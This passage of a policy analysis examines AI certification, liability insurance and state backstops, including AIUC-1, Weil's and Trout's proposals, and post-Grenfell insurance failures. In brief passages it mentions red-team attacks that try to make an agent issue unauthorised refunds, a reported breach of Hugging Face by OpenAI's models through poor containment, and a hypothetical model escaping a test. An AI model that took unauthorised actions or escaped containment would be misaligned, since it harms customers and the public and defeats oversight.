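An outside audit firm examines documents, code, settings and logs, while AIUC tests the agent, reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. AIUC also decides which firms may act as auditors. Schellman was the first, Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI offers an audit of the customer's policies and controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two describe it as a comprehensive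 and independent review of business risk from AI.

In AIUC's example test, someone tries to make an agent issue a refund it has no authority to give. The report records the pass mark, what went wrong, the fix and the retest result. A frontier evaluator could usefully copy this format.

Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes the first insurance policy to result from a certification. ElevenLabs makes AI voices, and the policy covers its voice agents' actions when customers use them. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. The policy insures ElevenLabs as the seller of the agents, so an audit firm that missed a fault would still need its own insurance.

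AIUC-1 requires the least testing where the possible harm is greatest. Outside experts must test for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised actions at least every three months. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, a company need only "implement or document guardrails". The difference may be sensible, because a company that builds a refund agent on somebody else's model can do little about the information on viruses that the model contains. But it is also roughly what one would expect from an insurer's standard, because insurers receive claims for bad refunds every year and almost none for biological attacks.

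In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company that wants a certificate also chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. Zeltser says the closest precedent is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses.

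That reply is reasonable, but it applies only to agents that AIUC also insures, and only up to the policy limit. A young company may also care more about this year's sales than about claims that arrive in three years. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC has raised $40 million. Its investors presumably want it to grow.

AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance and says that certificates should never replace a buyer's own judgement. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". AIUC-1 could cause this problem, and expose the insurer to many claims at once, if a hundred insured companies pass the same simulated attacks and those attacks miss a flaw the companies share.

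### Should the developer's insurer choose the evaluator?

In a July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes a law that would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess the developers' safety, using their own specialists or independent evaluators, and could withdraw cover from a developer that didn't fix its problems.

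Weil objects that the IVO laws and bills would typically let developers choose and pay their own verifiers, which rewards leniency. An insurer has reason to be strict because it pays when the evaluator misses something. If the developer's insurer had hired the evaluator in the hospital case, the false clearance might have cost that insurer $20 million.

An insurer would also have a reason to keep checking the developer. Weil expects yearly policies that cover the whole developer instead of a single model, with a new assessment after any major change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to let people download the model, or capabilities beyond those already tested. If the tests left the insurer unsure of the risk, it would charge more, so a developer could save money by giving evaluators better access.

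Evaluators would still need professional liability insurance under this system, because their client would be an insurer, which loses money directly when they wrongly clear a model and is experienced in suing to recover its losses.

### Lessons from toasters and cars

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the electrical testing bureau that fire insurers backed. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while working for those insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. UL's mark now appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

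Today manufacturers pay for UL's tests, which resembles the arrangement Weil objects to in AI. Weil explains that the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could burn, so they look for the UL mark and manufacturers want serious tests. Buyers of a frontier model have less reason to care because much of the risk falls on other people, such as the patients in the hospital case, who had not bought the model that harmed them.

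Weil also cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund to rate cars. Its ratings include how well a car avoids hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys. That makes it a better match for AI than UL is today.

But the institute works for insurers as a group, and no carmaker chooses it. Under Weil's proposal, the insurer would choose the evaluator, but each developer could still choose its insurer, so it could look for one known for ordering easy tests. Weil expects such insurers to lose money on claims, but the cyber insurers that Schwarcz and Wolff describe kept their inspections light because they worried more about losing customers. If insurers jointly funded one evaluator, as they do for cars, developers would find it harder to shop around. Trout prefers to solve the competition problem with a single specialised insurer for the major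 developers, ideally one they own together.

Both precedents also worked partly because losses were frequent. Fires and car crashes happen every day, so insurers could soon see whether a test predicted them. An insurer that covered a frontier developer might wait years for a claim large enough to show that the developer's evaluator was careless. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses. This shows that insurers will set a price without loss data, but not that the price will lead to better tests.

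### Why premiums would miss extreme risks

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme, very improbable catastrophes. An insurer can't pay more than it has, so it has no more at stake in losses beyond that amount than a paid auditor does.

For example, suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer with a $1 billion limit expects to pay only $1 million of that. If new tests led the developer to halve the risk, expected harm would fall by $50 million a year, but the insurer would save only $500,000. The insurer would not spend $2 million a year on those tests, even though they would be worth far more than that to the public.

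Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. But liability for false assessments could backfire. Trout notes that courts can already hold insurers liable when they take on serious safety work for customers, and that this can discourage such work. An insurer that feared such lawsuits might prefer narrow findings and long disclaimers, just as an evaluator might.

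Weil also argues that most precautions against ordinary losses reduce extreme risks too. Weil's example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Weak safeguards and poor containment caused it, and the same failures could lead to something far worse. An insurer that wanted to avoid ordinary hacking claims would want both problems fixed.

This argument is convincing for containment but less so for biology. A model's knowledge of viruses may never produce a small claim, so a lack of biological tests might not cost an insurer anything for years. If its policy excluded biological harm, the insurer would have no financial reason to order those tests.

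### Audits as information for insurers

Brundage and colleagues give insurers a more modest role in Appendix B of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would examine developers, and insurers would use the results to set prices and conditions. Without verified, standardised information, adverse selection could keep useful cover off the market. (Weil and two AIUC employees are among the paper's many contributors.)

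According to the appendix, premiums would also help people who never buy a policy. An insurer would combine what it knew about a developer's safety practices, past losses and possible harms into one price and keep updating it. If the price of covering a developer doubled, officials and the public would have a reason to ask why.

A change in a developer's premium might have little to do with safety. The premium can rise because the developer has more customers or because a rival insurer has left the market. It can also fall because the insurer has excluded the worst losses, which makes the developer look safer without reducing the danger. Anyone using premiums to measure risk would also need to see the exclusions and limits, but insurance contracts are usually private.

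Brundage and colleagues compare AI with early cyber insurance, which they say struggled until standardised security assessments supplied enough data. Schwarcz and Wolff give a less encouraging account, in which many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires. A standardised AI audit would have to give insurers more than questionnaire answers, such as test logs and the auditor's reasons for trusting the results, and insurers would need staff who could interpret them.

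According to the paper, insurance will probably work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Another appendix says that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both have more reason than the developer to want an accurate answer. It does not recommend a payment model and calls for more research.

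Some of that research would be fairly cheap. A developer and its insurer could each hire an evaluator to test the same model, and neither evaluator would see the other's results until both had finished. If the insurer's evaluators regularly found real problems that the developer's evaluators had missed, that would be some direct evidence for Weil's proposal.

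## What happens when cover is compulsory but insurers will not sell it?

When insurers stop selling compulsory cover, the people who need it have to stop work unless the government weakens the rules or takes on the risk. The UK government did both in England after the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017, which spread up the cladding of a London block of flats and killed 72 people. It let private building inspectors hold weaker policies, and it backed the insurance of some fire safety assessors. Notified bodies under the EU AI Act could face the same problem if insurers add AI exclusions to their policies.

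### The private building inspectors

People doing building work in England can ask the local council or hire a private firm to check it against the building regulations. The law used to call these firms approved inspectors. Like notified bodies, they checked compliance with legal requirements for clients who chose and paid them. Each needed professional indemnity and public liability insurance from a scheme that the housing secretary had approved. Councils needed neither, because the government regarded them as permanent bodies with enough money to pay claims.

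By 2019 only two brokers, Howden and Griffiths & Armour, could sell this insurance. Insurance Times reported that Howden's insurer had stopped writing professional indemnity cover at the end of 2018, and that underwriters often cited Grenfell as the turning point for construction insurance. Many of Howden's customers moved to Griffiths & Armour's scheme. Aedis Regulatory Services couldn't renew its policies and filed for liquidation.

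The number of firms that lost their cover is uncertain. ACAI, the inspectors' trade body, counted three closures by summer 2019, affecting more than 5% of live UK construction projects, and expected 15 by the end of October. Its chief executive then wrote that dozens of firms could not renew and that more than 10,000 major projects were on hold. LABC's *Is the building control sector really on the "cusp of disaster"?* rejected those claims and counted four firms without insurance and six more at risk. ACAI was lobbying for looser rules, while LABC represents the council teams that compete with private inspectors. Still, the counts of three closures and four uninsured firms are similar, so much of the disagreement was about what would happen next.

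The government did not settle the question. *Professions* (Malthouse, 2019), a minister's written answer to Parliament, called insurance "principally a matter for those professionals and their insurers". Neither that answer nor the ministry's letter that November announcing new rules gave a number of firms.

An inspector whose insurance had expired could not legally carry out inspections or issue certificates. LABC told building owners that unfinished work generally had to go to the council, because a second private inspector could not take over once construction had started. The owner then paid the council as well as the inspector. The inspector had no legal duty to pass on its records, and if records were missing, the council might have to open up finished work.

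Projects were delayed further because the council could not take over until someone cancelled the inspector's original notice. If the inspector had closed without cancelling it, only the person carrying out the work could do so. *Explanatory Notes* (2022), the official guide to the Building Safety Act, describes this as a significant problem. The Act let councils cancel notices themselves and created a procedure for moving a project to another private firm.

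### Weaker policies, then no approved policies

The government relaxed the insurance rules on 1 November 2019. Dissanayeke (2019), in *Changes to Structure of Approvals and Schemes of Insurance for Approved Inspectors*, announced a new scale for the excess, a cut in run-off cover for new projects from ten years to six, and permission for policies to exclude some kinds of work. *Criteria for schemes of insurance for approved inspectors* (2019) gives buildings over 18 metres and particular types of external cladding as examples of what policies could exclude. The minimum limits were still substantial: £5 million for each injury claim, £1 million for each other claim and £15 million for all claims in a year.

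An inspector with one of these exclusions could work only in a new second tier and had to tell its customers. Only fully insured firms could take on the excluded buildings. Older projects kept the protection they already had.

Australian states had made similar changes a few months earlier. Victoria began accepting policies that excluded external cladding, though the Victorian Building Authority advised firms to buy full cover if they could find it (*Professional indemnity insurance changes ease restrictions on building surveyors, inspectors*). Queensland allowed cladding exclusions until June 2021 and later extended the exemption to June 2023 (Queensland Government, *Professional indemnity insurance for building industry*). Such temporary exemptions are hard to end while insurers still refuse to sell full cover.

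England's looser rules did not solve the problem for long. In July 2021 Griffiths & Armour (2021) told inspectors that their policies would pay for fire safety claims only up to a separate inner limit and a total cap. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Building Safety Act 2022 (Consequential Amendments) (Approved Inspectors)* (2022) explains that the provider of the approved scheme in Wales would withdraw it in August 2022, after which no inspector could have complied with the law.

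The government kept the requirement for an approved insurance scheme until the last seller was leaving the market. The Building Safety Act then removed it just in time, on 28 July in Wales, and made the same change in England. Inspectors still had to be insured to stay on the professional register, but ministers no longer approved the terms.

### The external wall assessments

Fire safety assessors had a similar problem, although no law required their work. After Grenfell, mortgage lenders began asking for an EWS1 form, in which an expert reports whether a building's external walls are likely to need fire safety repairs. The form is a valuation tool and does not certify that a building is safe to live in. Flat owners without one could struggle to sell or remortgage. The assessors resemble evaluators of frontier models more than notified bodies, because people rely on their reports even where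 the law doesn't require them.

RICS, the surveyors' professional body, says that insurers first restricted cover for work on one kind of aluminium cladding, then began excluding fire safety from cover for all of a firm's professional work. During 2019 it became clear that fire safety cover was not available. Without insurance, few assessors would sign a form that could cost them millions of pounds.

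The government promised a state-backed scheme in February 2021 and opened it on 26 September 2022. In a June 2022 statement, a minister accepted unlimited liability for claims and put the expected losses at about £100 million (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Premiums were supposed to cover the whole cost. SCOR UK issued the policies, and the state reinsured them by promising to repay the insurer for all claims.

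DLUHC, the housing department at the time, set these terms:

- The assessor bought a separate policy for each building and paid a single premium, with no renewals.
- The limit was £2 million for buildings from 11 to 18 metres tall, £5 million up to 30 metres and £10 million above that.
- The assessor had to be on a register of qualified people, follow a published method called PAS 9980, use a standard contract and submit the finished form and report for audit.
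- The policy covered reliance on the form for valuation, not its use in a wider fire risk assessment.

An AI evaluator would find the first of these terms very useful. The policy was attached to the building and covered late claims, so an insurer could not remove cover for an old assessment by adding an exclusion the following year.

The scheme closed on 30 October 2023, 13 months into a planned five years. Norris (2025) told Parliament in *Update to Contingent Liability arising from the EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme* that private insurers were by then offering wider cover at competitive prices, and that the scheme had sold fewer policies than expected. The most it could lose was £70 million. If that figure is the sum of the policies' limits, the scheme sold between 7 and 35 policies.

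The government said its own actions had revived the market. The scheme probably contributed little, because it sold so few policies, although the prospect of a state competitor may have encouraged insurers to return. The low sales also meant that premiums did not offset the expected cost as planned. Claims remain possible until 2038, and taxpayers will pay for any beyond the premiums collected.

### An AI exclusion arrives at renewal

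Suppose a notified body certifies face-recognition and emotion-recognition systems. It has issued 40 certificates, and six more companies are waiting for a decision. In November 2028 its insurer announces that the policy starting on 1 January will exclude all losses connected with AI. The body asks every insurer its broker can find, and none will cover those losses.

A policy that excludes all AI losses is clearly not "appropriate" under Article 31(9), but a narrower exclusion would be harder to judge. If the insurer excluded only emotion recognition, the authority could copy England's second tier and restrict the designation to face recognition. The designation codes the EU added in 2026 make such a restriction fairly easy.

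That would deal with future work, but under a claims-made policy the old certificates would also lose their cover. England required insurers to preserve the earlier protection for old projects, but the AI Act has no such rule. The body should ask its outgoing insurer for run-off cover and, before the old policy ends, report any mistakes it already knows about.

The body must also tell its notifying authority, which must then investigate and choose whether to restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Suspension seems best for a competent body that might find another insurer in a few months. *Article 36* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets no deadline for the authority's decision, so the body may get a few weeks to look for cover.

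If an authority does nothing in order to avoid disruption, *Article 37* (compliance-ai-h.pages.dev) lets the European Commission ask the member state to correct the problem. If the member state doesn't, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

### Certificates already issued

The 40 certificates stay valid during a suspension if, within a month, the authority confirms that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and sets a timetable for fixing the problem. The authority could often confirm this, because a face-recognition system does not become less accurate when the body that certified it loses its insurance.

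The certificates can also stay valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no new ones during the suspension and can still monitor existing ones. If the body can't monitor them, each provider has three months to show that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

These rules protect the companies that hold certificates much better than the people their systems might harm. The stadium can keep using its face-recognition system, but if guards injure a wrongly identified supporter in March 2029, the notified body may have no insurance to cover his claim.

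Withdrawal is harsher on providers, because their certificates are extended for nine months only if another notified body takes over. The replacement must finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal, and national authorities can extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total. This works if one careless body has lost its insurance, but not if insurers have excluded AI for every certifier, because the replacement can't get cover either.

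A certificate that the body issued after its cover ended is more doubtful. The Act does not protect certificates that were "unduly issued", and a competitor could argue that this includes any certificate from an uninsured body. That argument might well fail, because the phrase more naturally describes a certificate for a system that didn't qualify for one. A body can spare its clients this dispute by ceasing to issue certificates on the day its cover ends.

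### Companies waiting for a certificate

The six applicants would have to wait or start again with another body. They cannot apply to two at once as a precaution, because Annex VII of the Act requires each applicant to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. If the law requires an outside assessment of their system, they cannot sell it in the meantime, and a small company with one product might not survive a year without sales.

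English builders could fall back on councils, which had a legal duty to take over projects from private inspectors and needed no insurance. The AI Act gives public authorities a comparable role only for certain users, such as the police and immigration services. Member states could set up a public notified body for everyone else, but recruiting enough AI assessors would take time.

No EU rule would stop a frontier evaluator from working after it lost its insurance. The evaluator would have to decide whether to keep testing at its own risk, and its clients might not notice that it was no longer insured.

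### Who would bear the loss?

A member state could use the exception in Article 31(9) and assume a notified body's liability under national law. It could also copy the EWS1 scheme and reinsure a private policy, in which case the body would still be insured and would not need the exception. Either way, taxpayers bear the losses, less any premiums the state collects. They also risk being left with the less careful certifiers if the careful ones buy private cover. England limited this risk by admitting only qualified assessors and auditing their work.

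Certifiers could instead insure themselves through a captive, which is an insurer that a company or group owns to cover its own risks, or a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own together. The largest audit firms use captives for much of their professional liability because commercial insurers offer them too little cover. In England, MHCLG's *Approved Inspectors* (2019) allowed a self-insurer or a guarantor to fund an approved scheme.

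A captive suits a certification group with a turnover of €2 billion much better than it suits a firm with 100 staff. Ten small notified bodies that each paid €300,000 into a mutual would have €3 million after a year, before expenses, which is less than one large claim. They could buy reinsurance, but only from the industry that had refused to insure them. If they shared a faulty test method, all ten might also need the money at once. An authority should therefore ask how much a captive or mutual could pay before accepting its policy as appropriate.

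A cap on liability could persuade insurers to return by limiting what they might have to pay. The EU already allows one for ship classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships and issue safety certificates on behalf of governments. Under Directive 2009/15/EC, a government that has had to compensate the victims of an accident can recover money from a negligent society. Member states may cap that recovery, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

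That cap limits what the society owes the government, so taxpayers bear the excess, but it doesn't stop victims from suing the society directly. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that survivors and relatives of people who died when the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* sank could in principle sue the Italian society RINA in Italy. Notified bodies under the AI Act would need a cap that also limited injured people's claims. Any loss above it would fall on those people unless the provider could pay.

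The last option is to require less insurance. This would be the easiest option in the EU, since Article 31(9) sets no minimum sum and an authority could accept a smaller policy without a new law. England's 2019 changes are a close example, although they cut the scope and duration of cover and kept high minimum limits. A lower sum helps only if insurers object to the size of the risk, not if they refuse to cover AI at all.

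Suppose a court orders a notified body to pay injured people €12 million. The provider is bankrupt, and the body has €2 million of its own.

| Way out | Closest real example | Who bears the €12 million |
|---|---|---|
| The state assumes all the liability | EWS1 scheme, with the state as reinsurer | Taxpayers: €12 million |
| A mutual with a €5 million limit | Large audit firms' captives | The mutual: €5 million; the body: €2 million; injured people: €5 million |
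| A €4 million legal cap, fully insured | Ship classification societies | The insurer: €4 million; injured people: €8 million |
| A required sum of only €1 million | England's weaker terms of 2019 | The insurer: €1 million; the body: €2 million; injured people: €9 million |

State reinsurance with a fixed limit and an end date looks like the best temporary solution for notified bodies. It keeps certificates available, gives injured people someone to claim from and lets private insurers take over when they are ready. But it has to be in place before it is needed. The Government Actuary's Department's *Enabling flat sales in high rise buildings* dates the department's work on the EWS1 scheme to 2020, yet the scheme opened 19 months after the government announced it. A delay that long would far exceed the nine months that the AI Act allows after a withdrawal.

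## Can catastrophic AI harms be insured at all?

Insurers can cover an AI accident that costs millions, and part of one that costs billions. A disaster on the scale of a pandemic would cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay, so governments and victims would bear most of the loss. An evaluator's own policy would cover a negligible share of it.

### What makes a risk insurable

The usual test of insurability comes from a 1982 book by Baruch Berliner. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, apply nine criteria based on it to generative AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compresses similar criteria into six. The table below applies the nine criteria to three losses:

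- the hospital attack, which cost $20 million;
- a software attack, in which criminals use a frontier model to find a flaw in a common business program and shut down a thousand companies in one weekend, at a cost of $10 billion;
- a pandemic started by someone who made a virus with a model's help, at a cost of $16 trillion.

| Criterion | Hospital attack | Software attack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
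| The loss happens by chance | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Insurers could survive the largest possible loss | Yes | Only with low limits | No |
| The average loss is manageable | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Not yet | No | No |
| Insurers can find out how risky a customer is | With inspections | With difficulty | With difficulty |
| The premium is adequate and affordable | Probably | For part of the loss | No |
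| Insurers would offer a useful limit | Yes | To single companies | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| The law allows cover | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These answers involve some judgement, and Jia and colleagues call their own ratings subjective. The most serious problems they found were the size of the largest loss, the size of the average loss and insurers' difficulty in checking what customers do. They considered ordinary businesses that use generative AI. A frontier developer would probably do worse on all three.

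The hospital attack fails only on frequency, which insurers should be able to estimate better as they collect claims. A bounded loss can be large enough to hurt an insurer without threatening the industry. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot software, according to EconoFact.

The software attack is harder to insure because the claims arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies a $10 million policy each, and every company has a 1% chance of a full loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million, and the total should exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If the losses all depend on the same flaw, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected loss is still $100 million a year,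 but an insurer with $1 billion in capital could survive only if the losses were independent.

The pandemic would cause losses too large to insure, whatever its probability. Insuring it also raises a public policy question, because a developer that expected insurers and taxpayers to pay for a catastrophe might take less care to avoid one.

An insurer can still sell a policy that pays out in a pandemic, as long as the policy has a limit. But victims would receive a tiny fraction of what they lost.

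### How much money is there?

According to Carrier Management's (2025) summary of a Financial Times report, people familiar with OpenAI's insurance policy said it covered emerging AI risks up to $300 million, while another person said the figure was significantly lower. They agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits OpenAI faced. *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025) quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for model providers. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

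Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, similarly warned investors that the company's insurance might not be enough for the harm an AI incident could cause, and that no single insurer might be able to cover a catastrophe (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so these warnings aren't forecasts. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much more ordinary loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too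 big*. Sellers also found that Anthropic had promised to reimburse some other parties without a cap.

Trout estimates that the largest single liability and property policies are in the low billions of dollars, and that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total. US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) of around $1.1 trillion in 2023. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, hold hundreds of billions more worldwide. This money also has to back all their other policies, such as those on homes and cars, so insurers could commit only a small part to AI.

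| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $5 million | The limit of the evaluator's specimen policy |
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 (disputed) |
| About $20 billion | The most cover any company can buy, in Trout's estimate |
| $1.1 trillion | Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers in 2023 |
| $16 trillion | Estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States |

The last figure comes from Weil's essay for AI Frontiers. Other estimates are lower, partly because they count different things. Trout and colleagues put the direct, health-related losses at more than $10 trillion. The specimen policy would cover one two-millionth of a $10 trillion loss.

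Even existing cover might not apply. Trout thinks it almost certain that current policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. If a hostile government used a model to shut down a power grid, a developer with $300 million of insurance could receive nothing.

### Could the developer pay?

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Its owners can lose only what the company has, so the threat of a larger award doesn't make them more careful.

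According to Trout (2025), Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion judgment, most AI start-ups probably could not, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic depended on whether investors would give them more money. The assessment of Anthropic is already out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay such a judgment six times over. But it also had about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, so after a catastrophe its suppliers might compete with the victims for the same money.

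Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence are bigger reasons why frontier developers take too little care than being judgment-proof is. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He may be right about a $20 billion accident, but no developer could pay for the pandemic, however rich its investors are.

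### How the nuclear layers work

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. One accident could have bankrupted an electricity company, and insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what operators owe and collects the money in layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for 2025:

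- The operator buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site.
- If the damage is greater, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.
- If a court finds that this may not be enough, they pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
- Congress then decides whether further disaster relief is needed.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as a self-insurance system for the industry. Operators pay for it only after an accident, through what the Act calls retrospective premiums.

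An accident that caused $50 billion of damage would divide up as follows:

| Layer | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | The policy for one site | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor operators | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Extra charge on operators | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.8 billion |
| Left for Congress or the victims | The remainder | $33.7 billion |

A company with ten reactors would owe about $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a strong interest in how its competitors run theirs. The victims could be sure of recovering only about a third of their losses, because Congress has promised only to consider further relief. If the accident had caused $10 billion of damage, they would have recovered all their losses, and each reactor's share would have been $100 million.

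The scheme has worked well for one modest accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer for an accident.

Copying this cost-sharing arrangement for AI would be difficult because there are few frontier developers. Six developers could raise $15 billion by paying $2.5 billion each, which the richest could afford. Raising $1 trillion would require about $167 billion from each. An AI catastrophe might also destroy investors' confidence in all six companies just when the payments were due.

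Deciding which losses qualify would also be harder for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor accident happens at a known site with a known owner, but an AI attack might involve a stolen model, a model that someone had downloaded and altered, or agents built on several companies' systems. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity need.

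### How terrorism insurance works

The United States created its terrorism insurance scheme after insurers had withdrawn coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion, mostly from the economic disruption that followed rather than from deaths and destroyed property. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and property developers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so aircraft stayed on the ground and large building projects stopped.

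Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the government pays part of very large losses. Under the terms in force since 2020, the government contributes only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total, and the government would pay the other $400 million.

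Total payments are capped at $100 billion a year. Weil points out that Congress chose this cap and could choose a different one for AI. The cap would have to be 160 times higher to cover losses on the scale of COVID-19.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal backstop under TRIA, although the Treasury can later recover some of its costs through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. They prefer the nuclear model because the industry has to pay a substantial share of losses first. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a staged backstop for AI, modeled on the nuclear scheme, to cover losses that hit many companies at once.

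Neither model would automatically help an evaluator. TRIA excludes professional liability insurance, so if Congress copied it for AI without changes, an evaluator's insurer would get no support.

### Trout's proposals

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers liable for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As in nuclear law, the developer would be liable even if it had been careful, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap what the developer owed. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would discourage development without making developers more careful. Developers would also have to buy insurance, because the most successful ones may be those that most underestimate the danger, and premiums would make them pay for some of the risk now.

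For an evaluator, the second feature matters most. If only the developer is liable, the families of people killed in a catastrophe can't sue the organisation that tested the model. This resembles the immunity in the FRONTIER Act, but it protects evaluators less. Trout and colleagues note that under such laws the liable company can usually still try to recover what it paid from others, so an evaluator would need the developer and its insurer to waive that right. Victims would be better protected than under the Act, because they could claim from the developer without having to prove that anybody was careless.

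*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against losses above what private insurers can cover, and charge them a fee for each large training run. If experts think a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee could be $100 million. A developer that halved the risk would save $50 million. A private insurer would have little reason to reward the same improvement, because most of the loss would be above its limit.

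The fee is only as good as the estimate behind it. Trout would survey outside experts and the developers themselves, and pay for answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an opinion and predicts what the others will say. The method then rewards opinions that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

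If 30% of experts put the risk above 1 in 10,000, but respondents had predicted that only 15% would, those 30% earn a positive score of log 2. In theory, respondents score highest by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Developers would have a reason to report low risks, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

Even honest experts can be wrong, and their survey answers can't be tested against disasters that haven't happened. If their estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fee could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. But a fee based on a rough estimate of the danger would probably still be better than the fees nuclear operators paid under an older government scheme, which depended only on a reactor's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely.

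Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, using quadratic financing to favour projects that several developers want. Under this method, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project gets $4 million if one developer gives $4 million, but $16 million if four developers give $1 million each, with the government adding the other $12 million. Developers could abuse the formula by agreeing to fund each other's projects, so the scheme would need rules against collusion.

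### Weil's remedies

Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance is meant for harms that private money can actually pay for. He suggests other tools for the rest.

One is shared residual liability, which resembles the second nuclear layer. If a developer caused a $100 billion disaster and could pay only $40 billion, five other frontier developers might each owe $12 billion. More money would be available for victims, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others. But a careful company would have to pay for a reckless one whose decisions it couldn't control. Reactor operators accept this partly because they have had decades to build a system for inspecting one another.

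The other tool is punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a model escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage before engineers stop it. If a court found that the same carelessness had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, it could order the developer to pay an extra $500 million. The developer would still be solvent, so it would have to pay, and it would know this before taking the risk.

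Trout objects that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and in the example they are 50 times the harm. Trout also argues that courts would struggle to estimate the probability, that small accidents revealing a risk of catastrophe might be hard to find, and that developers might decide good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

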